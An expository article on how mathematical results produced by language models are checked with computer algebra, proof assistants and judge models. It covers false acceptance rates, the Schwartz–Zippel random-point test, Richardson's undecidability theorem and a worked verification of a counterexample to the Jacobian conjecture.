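# Checking mathematical results produced by language models, with and without proof assistants and computer algebra

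## What it means to check a mathematical result, and when no reliable check exists

A check, or verifier, is any procedure that takes a claimed mathematical result and accepts it, rejects it or returns no verdict. A journal referee is a check, and so is a three-line program that multiplies two numbers and compares the product with a third. The effort of checking mattered less when the people who proved theorems also refereed them and proved few enough to keep up. Language models have changed that. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 machine-written manuscripts claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that people have limited attention and will not be able to keep up with sorting so much material.

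How much a reader learns when a check accepts a result depends on the check's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong results that it accepts. A check is reliable if this rate is known and negligible for the kind of claim being checked. A grader that makes no mistakes on school competition problems may still make them on operator algebras, where its false acceptance rate is unknown until someone measures it.

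### What a model can hand over

The simplest output is a final answer, such as a number or a yes or no. One research question in the test set from *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the answer 11504. A wrong model solution identified the right quantity to count, then miscounted and gave 170. Anyone who has the known answer can see immediately that 170 is wrong. Without it, somebody has to derive the answer again, because a bare number includes no reasoning to examine. A matching answer doesn't show that the solution is valid, since models sometimes reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) traces this problem through the literature on answer-only grading.

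A formula may equate two expressions for all values of their variables, or give a closed form for a sum or integral. One numerical disagreement refutes it, while agreement to fifty digits makes coincidence hard to believe but is not a proof. HorizonMath, a benchmark of unsolved problems, accepts a closed form if it matches a high-precision reference value. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that HorizonMath's makers call such formulas "best regarded as conjectures until proven".

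A counterexample is an object that violates a general claim, and it is often the easiest output to check. The Jacobian conjecture said that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures local stretching, is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, found with the model Claude Fable 5. To check it, a reader expands one determinant and finds two points with the same image. Other counterexamples are much harder to check. When an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026, its counterexample was an infinite family of point sets in which the number of unit distances grows faster than conjectured. No finite computation can confirm that growth rate, so five mathematicians had to work through the argument and publish a version they had verified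 themselves (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026, *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*).

A written proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, and only readers can judge whether it is correct. DeMillo and Lipton hold that a theorem becomes credible after people have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed it. Readers miss errors, however. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) tallies 656 papers on the preprint server arXiv and classes 5.95% as needing a central claim reworked and another 30.49% as having errors with a simple repair.

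A formal proof replaces prose with a sequence of formal statements $A_1, \ldots, A_n$. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, restates David Hilbert's definition, in which every $A_i$ either is an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, $A_j$ and $A_j \Rightarrow A_i$, and the last entry is the theorem. A program can check each line by comparing symbols, without interpreting them.

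### Why checking can be easier than finding

The number $2^{67}-1$ is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. It is not prime:

$$193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287 = 147{,}573{,}952{,}589{,}676{,}412{,}927.$$

Finding the smaller factor by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on would mean trying more than ten million primes, but checking the two factors takes only one multiplication, which can be done with a pencil in a few minutes. The factors are a certificate, which is extra data supplied with a result to make it easy to check. The check is equally reliable whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable model found the factors.

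The advantage applies only when a model produces an answer. If it fails to find factors of a number, a reader learns almost nothing about whether the number is prime. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the same limit in benchmarks that ask for objects that are hard to find but easy to test. A program can confirm that an object works, but the task has no solution if no such object exists. One benchmark's developers estimate that this is true of 10–40% of its problems. Most open problems do not fit the format anyway, because they ask for a proof of a general statement.

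A long written proof has no such shortcut. One wrong step can invalidate it, so the reader has to search every step for an error, which may look correct. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that bury a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the difficulty comes from searching for the error. They asked a model to judge whole solutions to research-level problems, and separately to judge one specific alleged error at a time. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of good from bad, the model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on single alleged errors.

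Gaps in a proof make it harder to check. First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI solutions in the project's second round tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps. Some appealed to "standard arguments", or to papers that do not contain the result cited. A referee who finds such a gap must do work the proof was supposed to spare them, either proving the missing claim or showing that it fails.

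### Three tools that return a verdict

A computer algebra system (CAS) is software that manipulates formulas exactly, so it keeps one third as a fraction instead of rounding it to 0.333. SymPy, SageMath and Mathematica are widely used examples. Given an expression and a command such as expand, factor, solve or integrate, a CAS returns another expression or a truth value. To test an identity, a user has the system simplify the difference of the two sides. If the result is 0, the identity has in effect passed the test. Any other result may mean that the identity is false, or only that the system did not find the right simplification. The system usually gives no proof with its answer, so the user has to trust the code.

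A proof assistant takes in a statement and a proof, both written in a formal language, and either accepts the proof or reports where it fails. Most work with language models uses Lean. Its final checking program, the kernel, is small enough for people to audit. A large shared library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, lets new proofs build on old ones. The method long predates language models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the four-colour theorem got a full formal proof in 2005 and the Kepler conjecture in 2014. The mathematics must first be translated into the formal language, a step called formalisation, or autoformalisation when an AI system does it.

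A judge model is a language model used to grade another model's answer or proof. It takes the problem and the candidate solution, sometimes with a reference solution or a marking scheme, and returns a critique and a grade. Son and colleagues use whole-number grades from 1 to 10. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) uses four categories: solved, partial, unsolved, and incomplete, which applies when the judge lacks the evidence to decide. Its judges must assess the argument as written and may not fill in a missing lemma. Judge models are popular because they need no formalisation and can be used on any written argument. But nothing guarantees that their grades follow from the mathematics, and their error rates vary with the model and the material.

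### How a reliable check can be missing

Some kinds of mathematical claims have no general checking procedure. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has whole-number solutions. Particular cases can still be easy. For example, $x^2 - 3y^2 = 2$ has no solutions because a square never leaves remainder 2 on division by 3. Any solution can be checked by substitution, but a search through candidates never ends if no solution exists. There is also no algorithm that can decide equality for all expressions involving sines, exponentials and absolute values. A conjecture may also be independent of the axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation has a proof to check.

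In other cases, a reliable check is known but takes too much work to carry out. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) presents a long proof that its author developed with generative AI. An independent, line-by-line human rederivation would settle whether the proof is correct, but the author states that nobody has completed one. The paper treats agreement among AI systems as a reason for further checking, not as a proof. Formalisation can take even more work, and for the Kepler conjecture it took over a decade.

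A reliable check can still be applied to the wrong claim. The Kepler conjecture is that equal spheres fill at most $\pi/\sqrt{18}$ of space, about 74%. Kallel and El Louadi relay the observation that its formal proof bounds the density inside a ball of radius $r$ by $\pi/\sqrt{18} + c/r$, where the constant $c$ may depend on the packing. The intended statement needs one $c$ for all packings. The proof assistant verified the statement it was given and could not detect this difference. Another program cannot simply compare the formal statement with the informal question, because it would need a formal version of the question, which would itself have to be checked against the informal one.

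### How much an acceptance is worth

When a check is unreliable, its acceptance of a proof only changes the odds that the proof is right. The size of the change depends on how often the model's proofs are right, how often the check accepts right proofs, and how often it accepts wrong ones. For the first of these, 20% is a realistic figure for 2025. That year the mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimisation algorithm, and about 80% of the model's arguments were wrong, according to an account quoted by Son and colleagues. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Ryu says, "I had to play the role of the verifier."

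Suppose also that a check accepts 90% of right proofs and 15% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, 200 are right and the check accepts 180 of them; 800 are wrong and it accepts 120. An accepted proof is therefore right with probability

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.12} = 60\%.$$

If $p$ is the share of proofs that are right, $a$ the share of right proofs that the check accepts, and $f$ its false acceptance rate, the probability that an accepted proof is right is $pa/(pa + (1-p)f)$. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is right by $a/f$, so if the odds are 1 to 4 before the check and $a/f = 6$, they become 6 to 4. Since $a$ cannot exceed 1, improvement must come almost entirely from lowering $f$.

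With $a$ fixed at 90%, an accepted proof is right with these probabilities:

| Share of proofs that are right | 30% of wrong proofs accepted | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 6% | 11% | 27% | 65% |
| 10% | 25% | 40% | 67% | 91% |
| 20% | 43% | 60% | 82% | 96% |
| 50% | 75% | 86% | 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 96% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |

Success rates as low as those in the upper rows do occur. On 398 research-level tasks in theoretical computer science, *TCSAlgBench* (2026) reports a success rate of 2.0% in a single run for Claude Opus 4.8 and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 AI proofs from First Proof's second round, excluding the weakest of the four systems and any proofs on which the referees disagreed. Only 3 of the 16 were correct. A check that works well on competition problems, where most proofs are right,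 can be nearly useless on research problems even if its error rates are the same.

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, does not show this. The check in the example is 86% accurate, but a check that rejects everything would be 80% accurate. Nie and colleagues instead count how many accepted proofs an expert must read for each correct one. That number is 1.67 in the example, and it would be about nine if only 2% of the proofs were correct. They want a verifier to reject as many wrong proofs as possible while keeping false rejections under a fixed cap, because a correct proof that is rejected may be the only correct one.

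In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 problems of Paul Erdős then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's own verifier accepted 212 responses. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of them, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) technically correct. Only 13 of the 63, or 6.5% of the 200, answered the question Erdős had meant. The verifier's false acceptance rate, meaning the share of all incorrect responses that it accepted, remains unknown because experts did not grade the responses it rejected.

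Requiring two independent runs of the example check to accept a proof would raise the probability that an accepted proof is correct from 60% to 90%. Real judge models tend to miss the same errors each time, though, and Nie and colleagues found that the gain from extra votes levels off. Repeating the *attempt* gives the check more chances to accept a wrong proof. If a model cannot solve a problem and submits ten wrong proofs with independent errors, the chance that the check accepts at least one is $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or 80%. The problem is worst for systems that build on their own accepted lemmas. If each lemma independently has a 60% chance of being correct, a chain of ten is sound with probability 0.6%. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares the accumulation of false lemmas to a denial-of-service attack.

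For an accepted proof to be right with 95% probability, the false acceptance rate must be no higher than about 1.2% if a fifth of the proofs checked are right, and about 0.1% if one in fifty is. Rates that small are hard to establish. If a check wrongly accepts none of $n$ wrong proofs, we can be 95% confident only that its false acceptance rate is below roughly $3/n$, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 proofs known to be wrong. The First Proof selection above contains 13, so a judge model that rejected all of them could still have a false acceptance rate of 20%.

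## Checking formulas and computed answers with computer algebra

A computer algebra system can test most claimed formulas in seconds. Its output is often only True or 0, which can mean that the system proved the formula, that the formula held at five sample values, or that the system correctly checked a different claim from the one intended. Four steps, taken in order, distinguish these cases.

1. Fix the reading of the claim. Decide what values each symbol may take, whether an equals sign states an identity or a condition to solve, and whether a decimal is exact or rounded.
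2. Choose a test, and work out beforehand what a pass and a failure would each establish.
3. Run the test, and keep the code, the complete output and the software version.
4. Record the kind of evidence it gave: a proof, a check of instances, or no verdict.

The checker fixes the interpretation of a formula before running any tool, because the interpretation can decide the verdict. The identity $\sqrt{x^2} = x$ holds for $x \ge 0$ and fails for every negative $x$. If the user declares $x$ positive, SymPy reduces the difference of the two sides to 0; without a declaration, it leaves the difference unchanged. Anyone who chooses an interpretation after seeing the output can choose the one that passes. For this reason, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, freeze the list of claims before any tool runs. They also have each piece of code described literally,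 as in "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only", and compare the description with the claim.

### Exact tests

Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AMTFV*, give a small example of the basic test, in which the system simplifies the difference of the two sides. A chocolate bar costs $c$ and a vanilla bar $c+2$. One customer buys one chocolate bar and three vanilla bars, another buys five chocolate bars, and a model says that the total is $8c+6$. The system simplifies

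$$c + 3(c+2) + 5c - (8c+6)$$

to $c$, so the answer is wrong (the total is $9c+6$). For polynomials this test always gives a verdict, because a polynomial has only one expanded form and is zero for all values exactly when every coefficient is zero. For other expressions the simplifier tries rewriting rules, and may run out of rules before it reaches 0. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025), in *ASyMOB*, mention a competition problem with the reference answer $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$, for which Mathematica returns $e^{\frac{1}{2}(\log x - 2\log 2)}$. The two are equal, but a program that compares them symbol by symbol would reject one of them.

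A claimed solution of an equation is easier to test, since the user only has to substitute it. A closed form for a sum can be tested in a similar way. If a model claims that the first $n$ cubes add up to $S(n) = n^2(n+1)^2/4$, the system can confirm that $S(n) - S(n-1) = n^3$ and that $S(0) = 0$. These two facts prove the formula for every $n$ by induction, so the system does not have to evaluate the sum.

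To test an integral, differentiate it. Shalyt and colleagues found an error this way round in GHOSTS, an older benchmark. The question asks for the integral of $2x - x^7\arctan 3$, and an answer with the full grade of 5 out of 5 was

$$x^2 - \tfrac{1}{7}x^8\arctan 3 + C.$$

Its derivative is $2x - \tfrac{8}{7}x^7\arctan 3$, which differs from the integrand by $\tfrac{1}{7}x^7\arctan 3$. The coefficient should have been $\tfrac{1}{8}$. This check is dependable because differentiation is far more mechanical than integration, but it is not enough for definite integrals. For example, the derivative of $-1/x$ is $1/x^2$, yet substituting the endpoints $-1$ and $1$ gives $-2$ for the integral of a function that is never negative. This happens because the antiderivative jumps at 0, so the user has to check separately for jumps between the endpoints.

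### Evaluation at random points

Checking a polynomial identity by expanding both sides can take too much computation. The product $(1+x_1)(1+x_2)\cdots(1+x_{50})$ is quick to evaluate for given numbers, but its expanded form has $2^{50}$ terms, about a million billion. A faster test is to substitute random numbers for the variables and compare the two sides. If the values differ, the identity is false. If they agree, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the probability that a false identity would have passed the test.

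Let $P$ be the difference of the two sides, and suppose that it is a non-zero polynomial of total degree $d$. Draw a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set $S$ of numbers. Then

$$\Pr[P = 0] \le \frac{d}{|S|}.$$

With one variable, this is the fact that a polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots. With more variables, let $k$ be the highest power of $x_1$ that occurs in $P$. The coefficient $Q$ of $x_1^k$ is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most $d-k$ in the remaining variables. If we draw those variables first, then by induction $Q$ vanishes with probability at most $(d-k)/|S|$. If $Q$ does not vanish, $P$ becomes a polynomial of degree $k$ in $x_1$ alone, and $x_1$ is one of its roots with probability at most $k/|S|$. The two bounds add up to $d/|S|$.

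For $d = 20$ and $|S| = 1{,}000{,}000$, a false identity passes at one random point with probability at most 20 in a million, or $2 \times 10^{-5}$. It passes at five independent points with probability at most

$$(2 \times 10^{-5})^5 = 3.2 \times 10^{-24}.$$

This makes the test a reliable check for polynomial identities. The bound covers every wrong polynomial of that degree, including one designed to deceive, so there is no need to measure a false acceptance rate on thousands of wrong examples.

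The bound holds only if the arithmetic is exact, the user knows a limit on the degree, and whoever proposes the identity doesn't know the test points in advance. If the test points are always 1, 2 and 3, for example, anyone can add $(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ to a correct formula and the result will still pass. With a single variable, checking enough points proves the identity, because a polynomial of degree at most 20 that is zero at 21 different points is zero everywhere.

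No such general bound exists for expressions with logarithms, roots or exponentials, or when the computer rounds. Shalyt and colleagues evaluate both expressions at five random values of each parameter. Agreement at those values is good evidence that the expressions are equal, but it doesn't guarantee it. The sampled range also matters, since $\sqrt{x^2} = x$ fails for negative $x$ but passes at any number of positive points. Precision matters too, since $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ and $640{,}320^3 + 744$ are different numbers that agree to about 30 significant digits, and ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16, cannot distinguish them.

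### Richardson's theorem

A better simplifier would recognise more equal expressions, but no simplifier can recognise them all. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it equals 0 for all values of its one real variable. The class consists of expressions built from the variable, rational numbers, $\pi$ and $\log 2$ by addition, multiplication and composition with the sine, exponential and absolute value functions.

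The proof turns questions about whole numbers into questions about formulas. It is easiest to follow with the help of Matiyasevich's later theorem that no algorithm decides which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. Take a polynomial $P$ with whole-number coefficients in $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, and form

$$F = P^2 + \sin^2(\pi x_1) + \cdots + \sin^2(\pi x_n).$$

Since $\sin(\pi x)$ is 0 only at whole numbers, $F$ is 0 exactly at the whole-number solutions of $P = 0$. One difficulty is that $F$ could come as close to 0 as we like without reaching it. Richardson's remedy amounts to multiplying the terms by factors that grow fast enough. After that, if $F < 1$ at any real point, rounding the coordinates of the point gives whole numbers at which $|P| < 1$. At whole numbers $P$ is itself a whole number, so it must be 0 there. Now consider

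$$h = |F - 1| - (F - 1).$$

This is 0 wherever $F \ge 1$ and positive wherever $F < 1$, so $h$ is 0 everywhere exactly when $P = 0$ has no whole-number solution. A further construction reduces the $n$ variables to one. A program that could always tell whether such an expression is identically 0 could therefore also tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution, and no program can do that.

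If an expression of Richardson's kind is not 0 everywhere, it is non-zero at some fraction, and a program that tries one fraction after another with growing precision will eventually find such a fraction. No comparable search can confirm every true identity. So when a simplifier returns something other than 0, it makes sense to evaluate the expression at a few points. A clearly non-zero value refutes the claimed identity. If every value is 0 to within rounding, the user has numerical evidence but no proof.

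Richardson's theorem also does not apply to large classes of formulas. Expanding both sides decides whether a polynomial identity holds, and a fraction of polynomials is zero when its numerator is. Most failures in practice are unrelated to undecidability. For example, a simplifier that cannot match $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$ with its exponential form lacks a rule.

### Correct answers and complete answers

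Suppose a model gives $\{0, 1\}$ as the solutions of $x^3 - x = 0$. Both values pass substitution, since $0 - 0 = 0$ and $1 - 1 = 0$. But $-1$ is also a solution, and substitution cannot reveal that it is missing because it tests only the values the model supplied.

A separate argument has to show that there are no others. Here the factorisation

$$x^3 - x = x(x-1)(x+1)$$

does it, since a product of real numbers is 0 only when one of its factors is. Counting also works: a cubic has at most three roots, so three different values that pass substitution must be all of them. Equations with sines or unknown whole numbers often have no such limit on the number of solutions, and completeness may then be the hardest part of the problem.

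The same gap appears when an answer claims a maximum. Evaluating the function at the proposed point confirms its value there but doesn't prove that no other point gives a larger one. Zou and colleagues built their system, AMTFV, partly to stop models from checking only the easier part. A language model first states everything the check must establish, such as the whole set of solutions or the global optimum, and a second component translates this into calls to exact tools. In tests with seven model configurations on 170 competition problems, AMTFV corrected 18.4% of the answers that were initially wrong and made 2.8% of the right ones wrong. A rival method that gave models feedback from running Python corrected 12.2% and made 4.2% wrong.

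Turning even 2.8% of correct answers into wrong ones matters when most answers are already right. At AMTFV's average rates, corrections and new errors cancel out when about 87% of the initial answers are correct. One configuration that started at 88.8% accuracy rose only to 89.4%, while another rose from 44.1% to 61.2%. The tools' arithmetic was exact throughout, but a language model still selected the computations and interpreted the results.

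### The Jacobian counterexample in full

Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture needs no completeness argument, which is one reason why people could check it so quickly. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recalls that Stephen Smale had put the conjecture on a 1998 list of 18 major problems for the 21st century. The formula that refuted it fits into a single post on X, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* points out. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, date the announcement to July 20, 2026 and give the map as

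$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}.$$

To refute the conjecture, the map must have a constant non-zero Jacobian determinant and no polynomial inverse. The determinant takes more work. Write $u = 1 + xy$, so that $xy = u-1$ and $4 + 3xy = 3u+1$. The matrix of partial derivatives, with one row for each component and one column each for $x$, $y$ and $z$, becomes

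$$\begin{pmatrix} 3yu^2z + y^3(6u+1) & 3xu^2z + y(12u^2-3u-1) & u^3 \\ (9u^2-6u)z + y^2(18u-6) & 6x^2uz + 27u^2-30u+4 & 3xu^2 \\ 8-6u-3x^2z & -3x^2 & -x^3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Expand the determinant along the last column. It is $u^3M_1 - 3xu^2M_2 - x^3M_3$, where $M_i$ is the two-by-two determinant that remains after deleting row $i$ and the last column. Collecting powers of $z$ gives:

| Power of $z$ | From $u^3M_1$ | From $-3xu^2M_2$ | From $-x^3M_3$ | Sum |
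| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $z^2$ | $18x^4u^4$ | $-27x^4u^4$ | $9x^4u^4$ | $0$ |
| $z$ | $x^2u^2(90u^3-120u^2+12u)$ | $-x^2u^2(135u^3-180u^2+18u+9)$ | $x^2u^2(45u^3-60u^2+6u+9)$ | $0$ |
| $1$ | $108u^6-270u^5+174u^4-14u^3$ | $-162u^6+405u^5-261u^4+3u^3+15u^2$ | $54u^6-135u^5+87u^4+11u^3-15u^2-2$ | $-2$ |

So the determinant is $-2$ for all $x$, $y$ and $z$.

For the other half, substitute two points. At $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ the map gives $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$ immediately. At $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ both $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ equal $-\tfrac12$, and the three components are

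$$-\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14, \qquad -\tfrac32 + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} = 0, \qquad 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0.$$

Two different points map to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, and an inverse would have to send it back to both, so no inverse of any kind can exist. A third point, $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, also maps there, though the argument needs only two.

A computer does all this at once. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a three-line Mathematica program, with one line to define the map and one for each computation. The random-point test would also be convincing. The components have degrees 7, 6 and 4, so the determinant has degree at most $6+5+3 = 14$. If the determinant were not identically $-2$, the probability that it would still equal $-2$ at all five random points from a set of a million would be at most $5.4 \times 10^{-25}$.

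*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, estimates how unlikely the cancellation looks. The Jacobian determinant of a general map of degree 7 in three variables can have degree 18, so $\binom{21}{3} - 1 = 1{,}329$ coefficients have to vanish for it to be constant. (The post gives the same formula but misprints its value as 1,299.) Tao considers it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would find such a map.

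### Symbolic checkers in practice

Most measurements of symbolic checkers come from benchmarks, in which a program compares a model's answer with a reference answer. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) reports detailed figures for one such checker and measures how much access to SageMath raises solve rates. Snopov and Magai gave 15 models 133 problems drawn from research papers, with and without tools, and obtained 3,990 predictions. Their checker parses the model's answer and the reference answer into SymPy and accepts the model's answer if the difference simplifies to 0.

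The checker accepted 39.2% of the predictions. Three judge models reviewed the other 60.8% and, by majority vote, overturned 30.8% of these rejections, or 747 answers. Nearly all of the 747 were equivalent to the reference but written in another form. The checker agreed with the final verdict in 81.3% of cases.

Only rejections went to the judges, so the 81.3% figure counts every acceptance by the checker as right and would miss any false acceptance. The results do show how often the checker rejects good answers. It had rejected 747 of the roughly 2,310 answers that were finally accepted, or almost a third. The share varied between models from 23% to 44%, and Snopov and Magai warn that small differences in the models' ranking are fragile as a result. The judges were unanimous in 97.2% of their verdicts, though judge models can share mistakes. The researchers also inspected 30% of these cases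 by hand.

Some errors occur before any algebra is done. In Shalyt and colleagues' pipeline, the standard parser failed to translate 18.5% of answers from typeset mathematics into SymPy, and a language model did the translation instead. In another benchmark, they found the reference answer $\frac12\sqrt{x}$ printed with a stray comma, as "$\frac12, \sqrt{x}$", which would make a deterministic program reject every correct response.

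A new result has no reference answer to compare with, but a program can still test the equations in its derivation one by one. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that does this while the model is still writing. It scans the text for completed equations, splits chains such as $a = b = c$ into pairs, and evaluates both sides at sampled values. It uses heuristics to select the equations that are probably meant as identities. One is to skip any equation whose two sides contain different variables, so that $x^2 + 2x + 1 = 0$, a condition to solve, does not count as an error.

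Each test ends in one of four outcomes: holds, fails, not evaluable or timeout. "Holds" means only that the values agreed. The program intervenes only when a test fails, and at most three times per question. It deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step, adds a remark with the two conflicting values, and lets the model continue. On 2,700 problems, this raised the accuracy of three open-weight models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points and lengthened the text by 6–7%. A test took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among the answers in which the program found an error and hardly changed among the rest. The method catches wrong signs and bad expansions, but it can't detect that a model has misread the problem if the calculations that follow are correct.

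### Three tools on the same claim

Different systems fail on different formulas, so it can help to run several. Eigner and colleagues built a tool that checks each claim in the Wolfram Language (the language of Mathematica), then in MATLAB, another system for symbolic and numerical computation, and finally in Lean. An AI agent writes the code for each system separately from the same fixed statement of the claim, to avoid copying a mistake from one program into the next. The tool then records each result as a general proof, an exact certificate, a check of one symbolic instance, numerical evidence with a stated tolerance, a failure, or a claim the system cannot express. It labels a claim "proved" only for the first two types of result. It labels a claim "refuted" only if there is a counterexample or a proof of the negation, so a failed simplification does not count as a refutation.

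In a trial on October 21, 2026, the researchers gave the tool two claims: that 6 divides $n^3 - n$ for every natural number $n$, and that the largest value of $xe^{-x}$ for $x \ge 0$ is 0.37. The second claim is ambiguous, and before running anything, the tool split it into an exact reading, in which the maximum is exactly 0.37, and a rounded one, in which it lies between 0.365 and 0.375.

| Claim | Wolfram Language | MATLAB | Lean |
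| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 divides $n^3-n$ | proved | proved, with one step outside the system | proved |
| Maximum is exactly 0.37 | refuted | no verdict | refuted |
| Maximum rounds to 0.37 | proved | no verdict | proved |

The true maximum of $xe^{-x}$ is $1/e = 0.36788\ldots$, at $x = 1$. MATLAB found this point and the value there but could not show that the function never goes higher. The Lean proof shows this using the inequality $t + 1 \le e^t$. Putting $t = x - 1$ gives $x \le e^{x-1}$, so $xe^{-x} \le 1/e$. Whether the original claim was true depends on what its author meant by 0.37, which a person has to judge.

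Eigner and colleagues offer the trial as an illustration and have not measured how many errors the tool catches. They also point out that the same AI writes the code for all three systems, so it may misread a claim in the same way three times, and the systems will then agree about the wrong statement.

### What a verdict of True leaves out

When Lean accepts a claim, other people can take the proof and check it again with their own copy of the program. A CAS usually offers nothing comparable. Khaitan and Ganesh (2025), in *O-Forge*, describe the problem in a system that proves inequalities up to a constant factor. One of their examples says that some constant $C$ satisfies

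$$xy \le C(x\log x + e^y) \quad \text{for all } x \ge 1,\ y \ge 0.$$

A language model proposes how to divide the range into pieces, here at $y = 2\log x$. Mathematica's Resolve command then tries to prove the inequality on each piece, and the system reports success if Resolve returns True for all of them. Khaitan and Ganesh trust Resolve to return True only when it has completed a proof, but it does not output the proof, and Mathematica's code is closed. They note the same drawback in Maple's equivalent command. If Resolve had a bug, users could not detect it from the output.

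In this example the missing proof costs little, because the division into pieces makes the rest easy by hand. If $y \le 2\log x$, then $xy \le 2x\log x$. If $y > 2\log x$, then $e^{y/2} > x$, and $e^{y/2}$ is always greater than $y$, so $e^y > xy$. Hence $C = 2$ works. It is often possible to get something checkable out of a CAS by asking for a certificate instead of a truth value. For the claim that $x^4 - 4x + 3$ is never negative, a bare True has to be taken on trust, while the identity

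$$x^4 - 4x + 3 = (x^2-1)^2 + 2(x-1)^2$$

proves it to anyone who can multiply out the right-hand side. For the Jacobian map, Ramos and colleagues went further and derived the determinant inside the proof assistant Isabelle, which confirms each algebraic step itself and imports no result from a CAS.

When a computed result has no certificate or formal proof, the evidence for it is a record of what somebody ran. *ALBILICH* (Gong, Zeng and Yang, 2026) presents a research system, Albilich, that records the mathematical question, exact code, output and software version for every CAS computation. Its verifier, a language model, reads the record and judges whether the computation supports the claim. The verifier does not rerun the code, so any error in the original run carries over into the proof.

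Gong and colleagues also require each record to state which finite set of cases the computation covered. A finite computation can settle a claim about finitely many cases, or refute a general claim by finding a counterexample. To prove a general claim, it needs a separate argument that the computed cases cover all the others. For example, $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every integer $n$ from 0 to 39, but at $n = 40$ it equals $1681 = 41^2$.

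MATLAB's proof that 6 divides $n^3 - n$ has the required argument. The system could not settle the claim directly, so the code wrote $n = 6k + r$, where the remainder $r$ is one of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Then

$$n^3 - n = 216k^3 + 108rk^2 + (18r^2-6)k + (r^3-r).$$

The first three coefficients are always multiples of 6, and so is $r^3 - r$, which takes the values 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120. These six cases prove the claim for every $n$, because every whole number leaves a remainder from 0 to 5 when divided by 6. That last fact appeared only in a code comment, which MATLAB could not check, and Eigner and colleagues marked the proof accordingly.

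The Jacobian counterexample raises the same issue in higher dimensions. A CAS can confirm a counterexample in three dimensions, then others in four and five, but it cannot check every dimension this way. Ramos and colleagues cover all higher dimensions with one construction. They add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged, and prove that the determinant stays the same and the colliding points still collide. The two-dimensional case remains open.

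In research problems, the argument that the checked cases cover every case can make up most of the proof. Albilich answered a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory, by showing that $\mathrm{PSL}_2(7)$, a group with 168 elements, has a property called total 3-closure. The property concerns all of the infinitely many ways the group's elements can permute a set so that different elements act differently. The proof reduces these to a finite list of configurations, checks the list with the computer algebra system GAP, and then uses a further argument to extend the result to all the original cases. If either the reduction or the extension is flawed, the theorem could be false even if GAP's output is correct.

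## What it establishes when a proof assistant accepts a proof

In Albilich's proof about $\mathrm{PSL}_2(7)$, only a language model checked the argument that connects GAP's finite list to the theorem. A proof assistant would also check that argument. But "accepted" can mean that an editor on the author's laptop showed a tick or that five separately written programs agreed, and the second is much stronger evidence.

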